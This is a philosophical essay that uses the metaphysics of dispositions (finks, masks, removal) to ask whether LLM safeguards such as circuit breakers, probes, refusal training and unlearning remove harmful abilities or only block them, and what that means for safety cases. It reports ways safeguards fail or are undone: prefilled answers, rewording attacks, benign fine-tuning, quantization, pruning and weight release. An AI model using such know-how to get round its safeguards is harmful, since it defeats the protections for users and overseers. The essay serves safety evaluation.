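Philosophers have tried to extend Lewis's analysis to masks. *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) agrees that the analysis handles finks but not masks, and proposes a reformulation meant to handle both. *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited* looks for ways to defend the analysis against masks and mimics, including in Lewis's own paper. Lewis's solution was to describe the stimulus more fully, for example by saying that a poison is disposed to kill when taken without its antidote. By the same method, one could say that the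 model is disposed to give a harmful answer when asked without a circuit breaker.

Bird objects to this method. Suppose someone takes dimercaprol, which is an antidote to arsenic but not to snake venom, and then dies from a cobra's bite. The venom's disposition to kill explains the death, but a disposition to kill *in the absence of any antidote to any poison* does not, because the person had taken an antidote to arsenic.

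The same problem would arise for models. Zou and colleagues trained separate circuit breakers on six categories of harm. Suppose a model whose circuit breaker covered only cybercrime gave a harmful answer on another subject. A disposition to give harmful answers when it has no circuit breaker could not explain this, since the model has one. We could change the condition to having no circuit breaker that covers the subject, but a safeguard can fail for many other reasons, such as unusual wording or an unusual language. We would have to keep adding conditions, which would require knowing how each safeguard works.

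### Which object has the disposition?

There are at least four candidates for the bearer.

The first is the base weights alone, which in the toy network means a first stage with weights 3 and 4 and the original reader. This network is disposed to give the harmful answer, and the adapter is an extrinsic mask. Both sides of the dispute over intrinsic finks can accept this. Real base weights are more complicated, because the models that Zou and colleagues started with already had some refusal training. The original Llama-3-8B seldom complied with plain harmful requests, so the adapter mainly blocks a disposition to comply under attack.

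The second candidate is the base weights together with the adapter. Handfield and Bird would compare it to the complete system of uranium, rods and fail-safe mechanism, and say that it has no harmful disposition. Philosophers who accept intrinsic masks, such as Clarke, could instead say that it has one and masks it.

The third candidate has merged weights. The toy network's first stage would have the weights 4 and −3, with no trace of 3 and 4. It would compute exactly what the second candidate computes, so no conversation could distinguish the two candidates.

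The fourth case is the model together with a halting probe. For the model alone, the probe is an extrinsic mask. The probes that Zou and colleagues tested on Llama-3-8B used activations from the final layer, so the model had done almost all its work on a token before the probe could react to it. Whether the probe is a mask or a fink for the running computation depends on what the software does after the probe reacts. If the software hides the text while the model keeps writing, the probe is a mask, like the steel plates around Handfield and Bird's fireplace, which contain the fire without weakening it. If the software ends the run, as in Zou and colleagues' version, the probe is a fink, like the sprinklers, because no computation remains to finish the harmful answer. Like a circuit breaker, a halting probe can therefore be a fink for the computation and a mask for the weights.

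In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek thinks that what a thing is disposed to do can depend on its environment. He suggests that one might widen the bearer in this way, assigning the disposition to the thing and its environment together. The disposition might then count as intrinsic, he says, but it would not belong to the original thing. Likewise, a claim that a model and probe together are not disposed to help with weapons is about the combined system rather than the model.

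Hájek also distinguishes ordinary words for dispositions, such as "fragile", from the philosophers' formula "disposed to give response r to stimulus s". He agrees with Lewis that the glass guarded by a sorcerer is fragile, but denies that it is disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer would prevent it. If he is right, a model behind a reliable probe could be *hazardous* even though it is not disposed to give harmful answers when asked. Zou and colleagues claim to remove "intrinsic model hazards", and "hazard" is an ordinary word of this kind, so low attack success rates would support their claim less than they would support the claim that the model is not disposed to give harmful answers when asked.

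Another easy mistake is to attribute a part's disposition to the whole model. Lewis discusses dispositions that come in pairs, such as a yellow disc's disposition to cause a certain sensation in him and his own disposition to have that sensation when he meets the disc. Suppose the meeting changed him so that no sensation followed. His disposition would be finkish, but the disc's would merely have no occasion to manifest, because it is a disposition to affect him as he was before the change. Similarly, the toy network's reader is still disposed to give (3, 4) a high score, but the rerouted first stage never produces (3, 4). If an experiment put harmful representations into a circuit-broken model's upper layers and got harmful text, it would establish something about those layers, but not that the complete model was disposed to write such text.

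Which candidate is the right bearer of the disposition depends on the purpose. Anyone who downloads the base weights and the adapter as separate files has both the first and second objects, while users who can only send requests to a company's server deal with the complete system.

### Verdicts of the four tests

The table takes the complete system as the bearer, including the safeguard, and gives each test's verdict on whether it has a disposition to give harmful answers. For filtered data, the response is a *correct* answer about the filtered subject. The tests are:

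- Duplicate test (Choi): does the system, or a duplicate of it, clearly have the disposition?
- Permanence test (Fara): an intrinsic factor can fink or mask a disposition only if it is temporary.
- Circumstances test (Kittle): in which circumstances, and in how large a share of cases, does the response follow?
- Removal test (Tugby): does a part ordinarily give the disposition, and can someone take out the safeguard without making any other positive change?

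| Safeguard | Duplicate | Permanence | Circumstances | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable adapter | Lacks it | Lacks it if the adapter stays on | Lacks it in most conditions tested | Has it |
| Merged adapter | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it in most conditions tested | No verdict |
| Learned refusal | Lacks it for plain requests | Lacks it for plain requests | Has it when an attacker starts the answer | No verdict |
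| Halting probe | Lacks it | Lacks it if the probe stays on | Lacks it in most conditions tested | Has it |
| Filtered data | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it unless the user supplies the facts | No verdict |

The duplicate test gives the same verdict for every working safeguard, because every duplicate of the system includes the safeguard. It therefore can't distinguish a blocked ability from a missing one. On this test, the rerouted toy network and the network with the zeroed reader both lack the disposition, even though the rerouted network produces the answer again when someone detaches the adapter. If we treated the model without its halting probe as the bearer of the disposition, the verdict in the halting probe's row would change to "has it".

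The separable adapter is a hard case for the permanence test. Fara's examples were milk in the stomach, which soon passes through by itself, and an operation that improves a man's digestion for good. An adapter does not go away by itself, but someone with the files can detach it in moments. If "temporary" means *easy to end*, the adapter is temporary and can mask a disposition, but if it means *short-lived when left alone*, the adapter is permanent and the system lacks the disposition.

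Fara's example of a rectangular brick supports the second reading. Fara treats the brick's corners as a permanent feature, even though a person with a chisel could round them off fairly quickly. The table therefore lists the system as lacking the disposition if the adapter stays on. If a company switched the adapter on for some users and off for others, it would be more plausible that the adapter masks a disposition the system keeps.

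Learned refusal raises the same question, because a little further training can undo it. But it does not wear off by itself, so it is permanent on the second reading.

### Circumstances and chance

The circumstances test, which Kittle proposed in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, is the only one of the four that clearly separates ordinary refusal training from rerouting. When an attacker wrote the opening words of a harmful answer, the original Llama-3-8B usually continued it. The model therefore had a strong disposition to continue harmful answers already begun, and a much weaker one to answer plain harmful requests. After rerouting, it almost never continued such answers, so on this test rerouting removed a disposition that refusal training had left in place.

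However, this verdict is only about behaviour, because the test holds the model's intrinsic properties fixed and counts responses. It doesn't show whether the causal basis is still there. Choi also denies that Kittle's method separates real intrinsic masks from absurd ones.

Language models complicate the tests because software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Hájek calls a disposition *minkish* if a thing has it but might not display it when the stimulus arrives. For example, a glass with a 90% chance of breaking when struck is still fragile if it happens to survive one blow. Likewise, a model with no safeguard can refuse once by chance and still have its harmful disposition, without anything inside it having finked or masked that disposition.

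Hájek argues that such cases refute Lewis's reformed analysis as well as the simple one. The reformed analysis requires the basis and the blow to cause the breaking. If the glass might not break, it isn't true that the basis and the blow would cause it to break, since nothing causes an event that doesn't happen. On a strict reading of Lewis's analysis, a model would not be disposed to comply even if it complied with nine harmful requests out of ten. The analysis must make some allowance for chance before it can be applied to sampled answers.

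Once we make that allowance, we have to decide how often a response must follow. Hájek thinks it can be less than half the time. He suggests we might truly say that rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when provoked, compared with more docile snakes, even if most provocations don't lead to an attack. The rerouted Mistral-7B complied with 23.3% of harmful requests when another model kept rewording them. That might be enough for a disposition compared with a model that almost never complies, but not compared with the original, which complied 69.5% of the time under the same attack.

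The share also depends on how we count the cases. One of Hájek's glasses is fragile but would survive a blow to one small, strong spot. A safeguarded model can be the reverse, like a sturdy glass with a small weak spot. If we count every way of wording a harmful request, the wordings that get past the safeguard may be a tiny share. But attackers search for those wordings and reuse the ones they find, so the share of *actual* attempts that succeed could be much larger. The circumstances test can account for this if the circumstances include a determined attacker. The model may then have a disposition under attack that it lacks in ordinary use, just as Kittle's metal rod is disposed to break near absolute zero but not in a kitchen.

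### Taking out an adapter or a probe

The halting probe is the clearest positive case under Tugby's removal test. The model is a part that would ordinarily give the system the disposition, and someone can switch off the probe without changing the model. The system closely resembles Batfink, a robot with a charged battery and a modulator that disconnects the battery when someone touches the robot. In both, the safeguard acts only when it detects the stimulus or the start of the response.

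A separable adapter also passes. The base weights are a part in the everyday sense, since they may even be a separate file, and deleting the adapter leaves them unchanged. Unlike Batfink's modulator, an adapter takes part in every computation, including harmless ones, but Tugby's conditions do not require a safeguard to be idle most of the time.

The test shows that the package contains a part that would give harmful answers by itself, and that someone could take this part out. Handfield and Bird could still reply, as they could about Batfink, that only the part has the disposition.

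### Is subtracting a merged adapter a positive change?

Merging the toy network's adapter leaves the first stage with weights of 4 and −3. Subtracting 1 from the first weight and −7 from the second restores the original. One could describe this as pure removal, because it takes away exactly what the developer added. If so, the merged model meets the removal condition, as the separable one does.

But subtracting −7 is the same operation as adding 7, and nothing in the network makes one description better than the other. The first weight changes from 4 to 3 and the second from −3 to 4, but neither disappears. Having a weight of 4 instead of −3 is therefore not an absence in the way that Batfink's lack of a modulator is. The change is more like alloying aluminium, which alters the metal's make-up. A separable adapter is different because the numbers 1 and −7 are stored separately in the file,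 so deleting them leaves only the other numbers.

The merged weights, 4 and −3, can be split in infinitely many ways. A defender of the first description could say that the original weights are still in them, since 4 is 3 + 1 and −3 is 4 − 7, but they can equally be written as 5 − 1 and 0 − 3. Tugby rejected the idea that a solid brick has a spherical part because one could find any other shape in it just as easily. The same reasoning counts against finding the original weights in the merged ones.

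The network's history is what singles out 3 and 4, and history isn't intrinsic. Another developer could train a network from scratch, without an adapter, and happen to end up with 4 and −3. That network would be a duplicate of the merged one. If dispositions are intrinsic, the two must have the same dispositions, so the merged network can't have a masked harmful disposition just because a developer once added an adapter to it.

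Handfield and Bird discuss a similar proposal in their argument about rule-following. One might assign Saul's disposition to add to a group of his properties, such as the arrangement of his neurons considered apart from their tendency to decay, rather than to a physical part of him. They answer that Saul also has the larger group of properties that includes this tendency, so we need a principled reason for preferring the smaller group. Someone who wants to consider a merged model's original weights apart from the adapter needs the same kind of reason.

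Subtracting a merged adapter is therefore probably a positive change. The merged model fails the removal condition and seems to fail the part condition too. The separable and merged versions give identical answers to every input, yet under the test the separable version has a harmful disposition, while it remains open whether the merged version has one. Tugby could accept this result because the versions have different parts and respond differently to tampering. Someone who thinks a model's dispositions are just tendencies to respond to prompts would find it harder to accept.

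The merged model's failure to meet Tugby's conditions is not evidence that it is safe, since those conditions are sufficient for a finkable disposition but may not be necessary. On Lewis's analysis, the merged toy network is not disposed to give the harmful answer, because it still has the reader but its first stage no longer supplies the rest of what the answer needs. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with a circuit-broken model suggests that a real merged model may have kept much more than a reader.

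With an open-weight model such as Llama-3-8B, an attacker does not need to subtract anything, because the original can be downloaded. But the original is a different model, so its availability is irrelevant to what the merged model is disposed to do.

### Learned refusal and filtered data

Learned refusal is harder to remove than an adapter because it has no clear boundary. Frank identified an attention head that seems to trigger refusal, but Phi-4-mini still refused harmful requests when its corresponding head was inactive. In their study of toxic language, Yang and colleagues found that the effects of preference training were even more widely spread. The harmful disposition and the safeguard may not occupy separate parts of the model.

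One could treat the refusal direction as the safeguard and set that component of the activations to zero. In one respect this looks more like removal than subtracting an adapter does, because zero naturally represents the absence of a component. But the direction may also affect other behavior, so setting it to zero could remove more than the refusals. Tugby's condition requires that the removal make no other *positive* change, and losing some other ability might not count as one. It is unclear which part would satisfy the part condition, so the table lists no verdict.

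A model trained on filtered data never acquires the harmful disposition, so there is nothing to remove. If it has never learned certain facts about a pathogen, it is like the toy network with the zeroed reader and needs new information before it can answer correctly. Gaining that information is a positive change on any reasonable understanding of the term. The model has at most what Shoemaker calls a conditional power, like the butter that could cut wood if it turned to steel. When a user includes a passage with the facts in the prompt, the model can often find the answer there, but this shows a disposition to use information it receives, not a masked disposition to supply it.

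Tugby's test again gives no result, but by the other three tests the filtered model lacks the disposition to answer correctly. It also lacks that disposition on Lewis's analysis, because there is no causal basis to keep in place. These results apply only to correct answers. If the disposition is instead to *attempt* to help when asked for help with a weapon, the filtered model may have it as strongly as any other model, though its answer will be wrong.

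## What each verdict supports in a safety claim

A developer can support a model's release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and AI companies have recently taken them up. The arguments a developer can make depend partly on whether a safeguard removes a harmful ability or only blocks it.

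### Inability and safeguards

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published it and lifted every restriction. A control argument is that the system could not cause one given the measures around it, such as a monitor. A trustworthiness argument is that the system reliably behaves well, even though it could cause harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have reason to trust.

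Removal supports an inability argument. A model that has lost the causal basis for writing correct instructions for a weapon still can't write them when its restrictions are lifted. A fink or mask supports only a control or trustworthiness argument, because it prevents harm only while it works. A halting probe supports a control argument, since it monitors the model's computation and stops it. Refusal training better fits a trustworthiness argument, since it affects what a model does with abilities it keeps. Zou and colleagues claim that circuit breakers remove hazards, which would support an inability argument, but there is evidence that the knowledge survives, so circuit breakers support only a control or trustworthiness argument.

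Rejecting intrinsic finks doesn't turn a safeguard argument into an inability argument. Handfield and Bird would say that a model with a working, merged circuit breaker has no harmful disposition. But an inability argument also covers altered versions of the model, so a verdict about the unaltered model isn't enough. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues require evidence that the model fails at harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it on them, and evidence that this fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

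Removal also has limits. A model that lacks certain facts can still use them when a prompt supplies them, although O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for a passage containing those facts could also read it without the model's help. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues classify erasing knowledge as a form of control, and expect the developer to keep checking that the model hasn't relearned it. They also point out that many ways of causing harm, such as persuading people to help, don't depend on particular facts.

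Inability arguments may no longer work for the most capable models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an imaginary developer's model could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. This rules out an inability argument, so the developer argues instead that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold.

To support this, testers try to get the safeguarded model to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests they get fulfilled and how long it takes. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would put in that much effort, and how much the model would then help them. Unlike an inability argument, the case also relies on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the model is in use.

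Google DeepMind draws a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where a developer bases its safety argument on the model's inability to cause harm until the model has dangerous capabilities, and on mitigations after that. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the company's new processes, along with several layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of use.

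### Where the verdicts make different predictions

As long as a safeguard works, a model with a blocked ability can give the same answers as a model that lacks the ability. The two models can behave differently under four conditions.

| Condition | If the ability is gone | If something blocks it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | The model fails however someone words the request, unless the prompt supplies what is missing | A request that the safeguard doesn't recognise may get an answer | For removal, failure even after training on the task; for a safeguard, long searches by skilled testers |
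| Further training | Unrelated training doesn't bring the ability back | Unrelated training may bring it back | Repeated tests during harmless training, compared with a model that never had the ability |
| Compression | The compressed model lacks it too | Compression may weaken the safeguard and leave the ability | Separate tests of every compressed version |
| Release of the weights | Someone has to teach the model the ability | Someone only has to disable the safeguard | Tests before release in which experts train the model for the harmful task |

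Any safeguard that has to recognise something can fail on unfamiliar inputs. This includes circuit breakers, whose protection depends partly on which kinds of harm their training covered. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues warn that an input too rare to appear in testing may still appear in use, because users send far more inputs than testers do. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues therefore want testers to be properly resourced, paid to succeed, and on average more competent than the attackers the developer is worried about. Even if such testers find no weakness, one may still exist.

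### Harmless further training

Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents without intending to weaken the safeguards. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how such fine-tuning affects learned refusal in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They used three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: the standard chat model, and two with extra training on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. They then trained every version on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers without refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each version complied with before and after training on 100 or 5,000 of these examples.

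| Model | Before | All weights, 100 | All weights, 5,000 | Adapter, 100 | Adapter, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, standard | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
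| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

A perfect refusal score before fine-tuning did not predict how long refusal would last. The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples refused every harmful request at first, but after training on 100 harmless examples it complied more often than the standard model did. That training took only 25 weight updates, from five passes through the data in batches of 20. Choosing the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training helped somewhat, but Llama still complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

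However, the training lowered the standard Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With an adapter, the score stayed at 68.2%, and compliance hardly changed after 100 examples but rose after 5,000. How much refusal survives therefore depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. Guo and colleagues tested only two mid-sized models, in English. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B became less safe after fine-tuning on mathematics, sentiment and code data.

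Guo and colleagues then looked for what remained of the refusal mechanism. When they translated each layer's activations into scores for words, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and further. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. That result is weak evidence of where the damage was. The final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would carry over the original response wherever the change had begun.

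The recovery results are more informative. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough to restore refusal after training on 5,000. Starting the answer with an apology, without any retraining, lowered compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. An apology adds no information about harm, but it makes refusal the natural way to continue. The harmless training therefore seems to have masked the disposition to refuse rather than removed it, so safeguards can be masked as well as harmful dispositions.

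Hu and colleagues found that small amounts of loosely related, harmless text can also bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, as discussed in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions cases in which ten unrelated examples were enough. This fits what O'Brien and colleagues saw when they trained a circuit-broken model on Wikipedia articles.

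Some newer methods withstand further training better. *RepSelect* (2026) describes an unlearning method tested on biology knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B. Later training on 282 documents, either general biology text or unrelated Wikipedia articles, raised the probability of the suppressed answers by at most 0.1 points. This shows that the safeguard survives training on harmless text. To show that the knowledge was removed, researchers would also have to train the model on the suppressed subject and find that it learns about as slowly as a model that never had that knowledge.

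### Compression

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. One method, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values, such as the 16 that four bits allow. Suppose a weight is 0.32 and unlearning changes it to 0.34. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, both numbers round to 0.3, and the effect of unlearning on that weight disappears.

*QUAIL* (2026) found that this happens on a large scale. After 4-bit quantization, over 99.9% of the weights matched those of the quantized original model, and in some cases 80% or more of the "forgotten" knowledge returned. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), unlearning in Llama-2-7B mostly survived 8-bit quantization, which has finer steps, but often did not survive 4-bit quantization.

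If rounding an unlearned model's weights brings knowledge back, that is strong evidence that the model still contained it. Unlike detaching an adapter, rounding uses only the unlearned weights and adds no facts about the subject, so any knowledge that returns must have been recoverable from those weights.

Surviving quantization is much weaker evidence of removal, because a large enough mask also survives rounding. The adapter in the toy network changed the weights from 3 and 4 to 4 and −3. Rounding to the nearest whole number would leave that change intact, even though the network still has the reader that produces the harmful answer. *KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method whose effects lasted through both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, and the method in *RepSelect* passed similar tests. These results show that the methods are robust to compression, but not that the knowledge is gone.

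The effect on refusal is less predictable. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization can weaken a model's tendency to refuse or unintentionally strengthen it. Pruning, which deletes parts of a model, seems riskier. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization preserved coherent refusals better than pruning did in the models it tested. With pruning, safety behaviour changed sharply when the share of deleted weights rose from 30% to 50%.

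*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) tested small language models after deleting whole layers. Depending on the model family, the models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. Developers usually retrain a pruned model to repair it. One Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones before pruning. Retraining with safety data roughly restored both rates, but retraining without it left the model refusing 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Someone who tested only harmless requests would have thought the model retrained without safety data was much improved.

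### Releasing the weights

Users can only send requests to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and change its weights. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues' framework allows only an inability argument for an open-weight model, because control and trustworthiness arguments both depend on the weights being secure. For such a model, it doesn't matter whether a circuit breaker masks a harmful disposition or means that the model has none, because the developer can't keep the circuit breaker in place.

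*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, and that companies hosting their models can control and monitor them more closely. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what it could do after harmful fine-tuning. Few developers seem to publish such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported pre-release tests of this kind.

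Even removal gives only a limited guarantee for an open-weight model, because people can teach the model what it lacks. The guarantee depends on how much money and effort the teaching takes. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests, and think that truly dangerous text may be harder to obtain. But they say nobody yet understands well how the effort of collecting such text relates to how much a model learns from it.

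### A fixed system behind an interface

Suppose a company hosts a model with a circuit breaker, keeps the weights secure and never changes the system. Users interact only with the complete system, so if it never gives them harmful answers, they are as safe as they would be with a model that had lost the ability to give them. Whether the system has a masked disposition seems to make no practical difference to these users, just as the poison in Choi's rice makes none to someone who eats it, because the rice always contains the antidote too.

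This view has a lot in its favour. Harm depends on the answers people receive. The safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues includes an estimate of the risk from the model without safeguards, but its claim is that the risk is low enough with them in place. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues think control arguments can in principle be as strong as inability arguments and will remain usable for more capable models. A company may also want to keep an ability in its model for vetted users, such as scientists who study pathogens.

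But hosted systems rarely stay the same. In Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' example, the developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours to correct newly discovered weaknesses. A real company might also quantize the model to save money, fine-tune it for a customer or give it a search tool. A circuit breaker can pass Fara's permanence test because it lasts as long as nobody interferes with it, and still fail when the developer makes one of these changes.

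After changing a model, the company has to decide which old test results still apply. If the model failed to answer because it had never learned the facts, fine-tuning it on customer-service conversations won't supply them, and the old result probably still holds. A search tool might supply them, so the company would need to test the model with the tool. If a circuit breaker was blocking the answer, even the customer-service training could affect the block, so the company would have to test the safeguard again.

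Retesting after every change, as a defender of the fixed-system view might propose, would work whatever the verdict if the tests were quick and the company controlled all the changes. But Anthropic's testers spent about 1,700 hours on the classifier system described earlier, and nobody could repeat that after each daily update. Daily updates might do less damage than the training in Guo and colleagues' experiments, though, because the updates would include safety examples, and a few of those were enough to restore refusal.

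Feakins and colleagues object more generally to safety cases that rest mainly on a system's good behaviour in tests at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. They want a safety case to cover a system from the start of development until it goes out of use. For a model with a circuit breaker, that would require identifying which planned changes could disable the circuit breaker and what the model could do if that happened.
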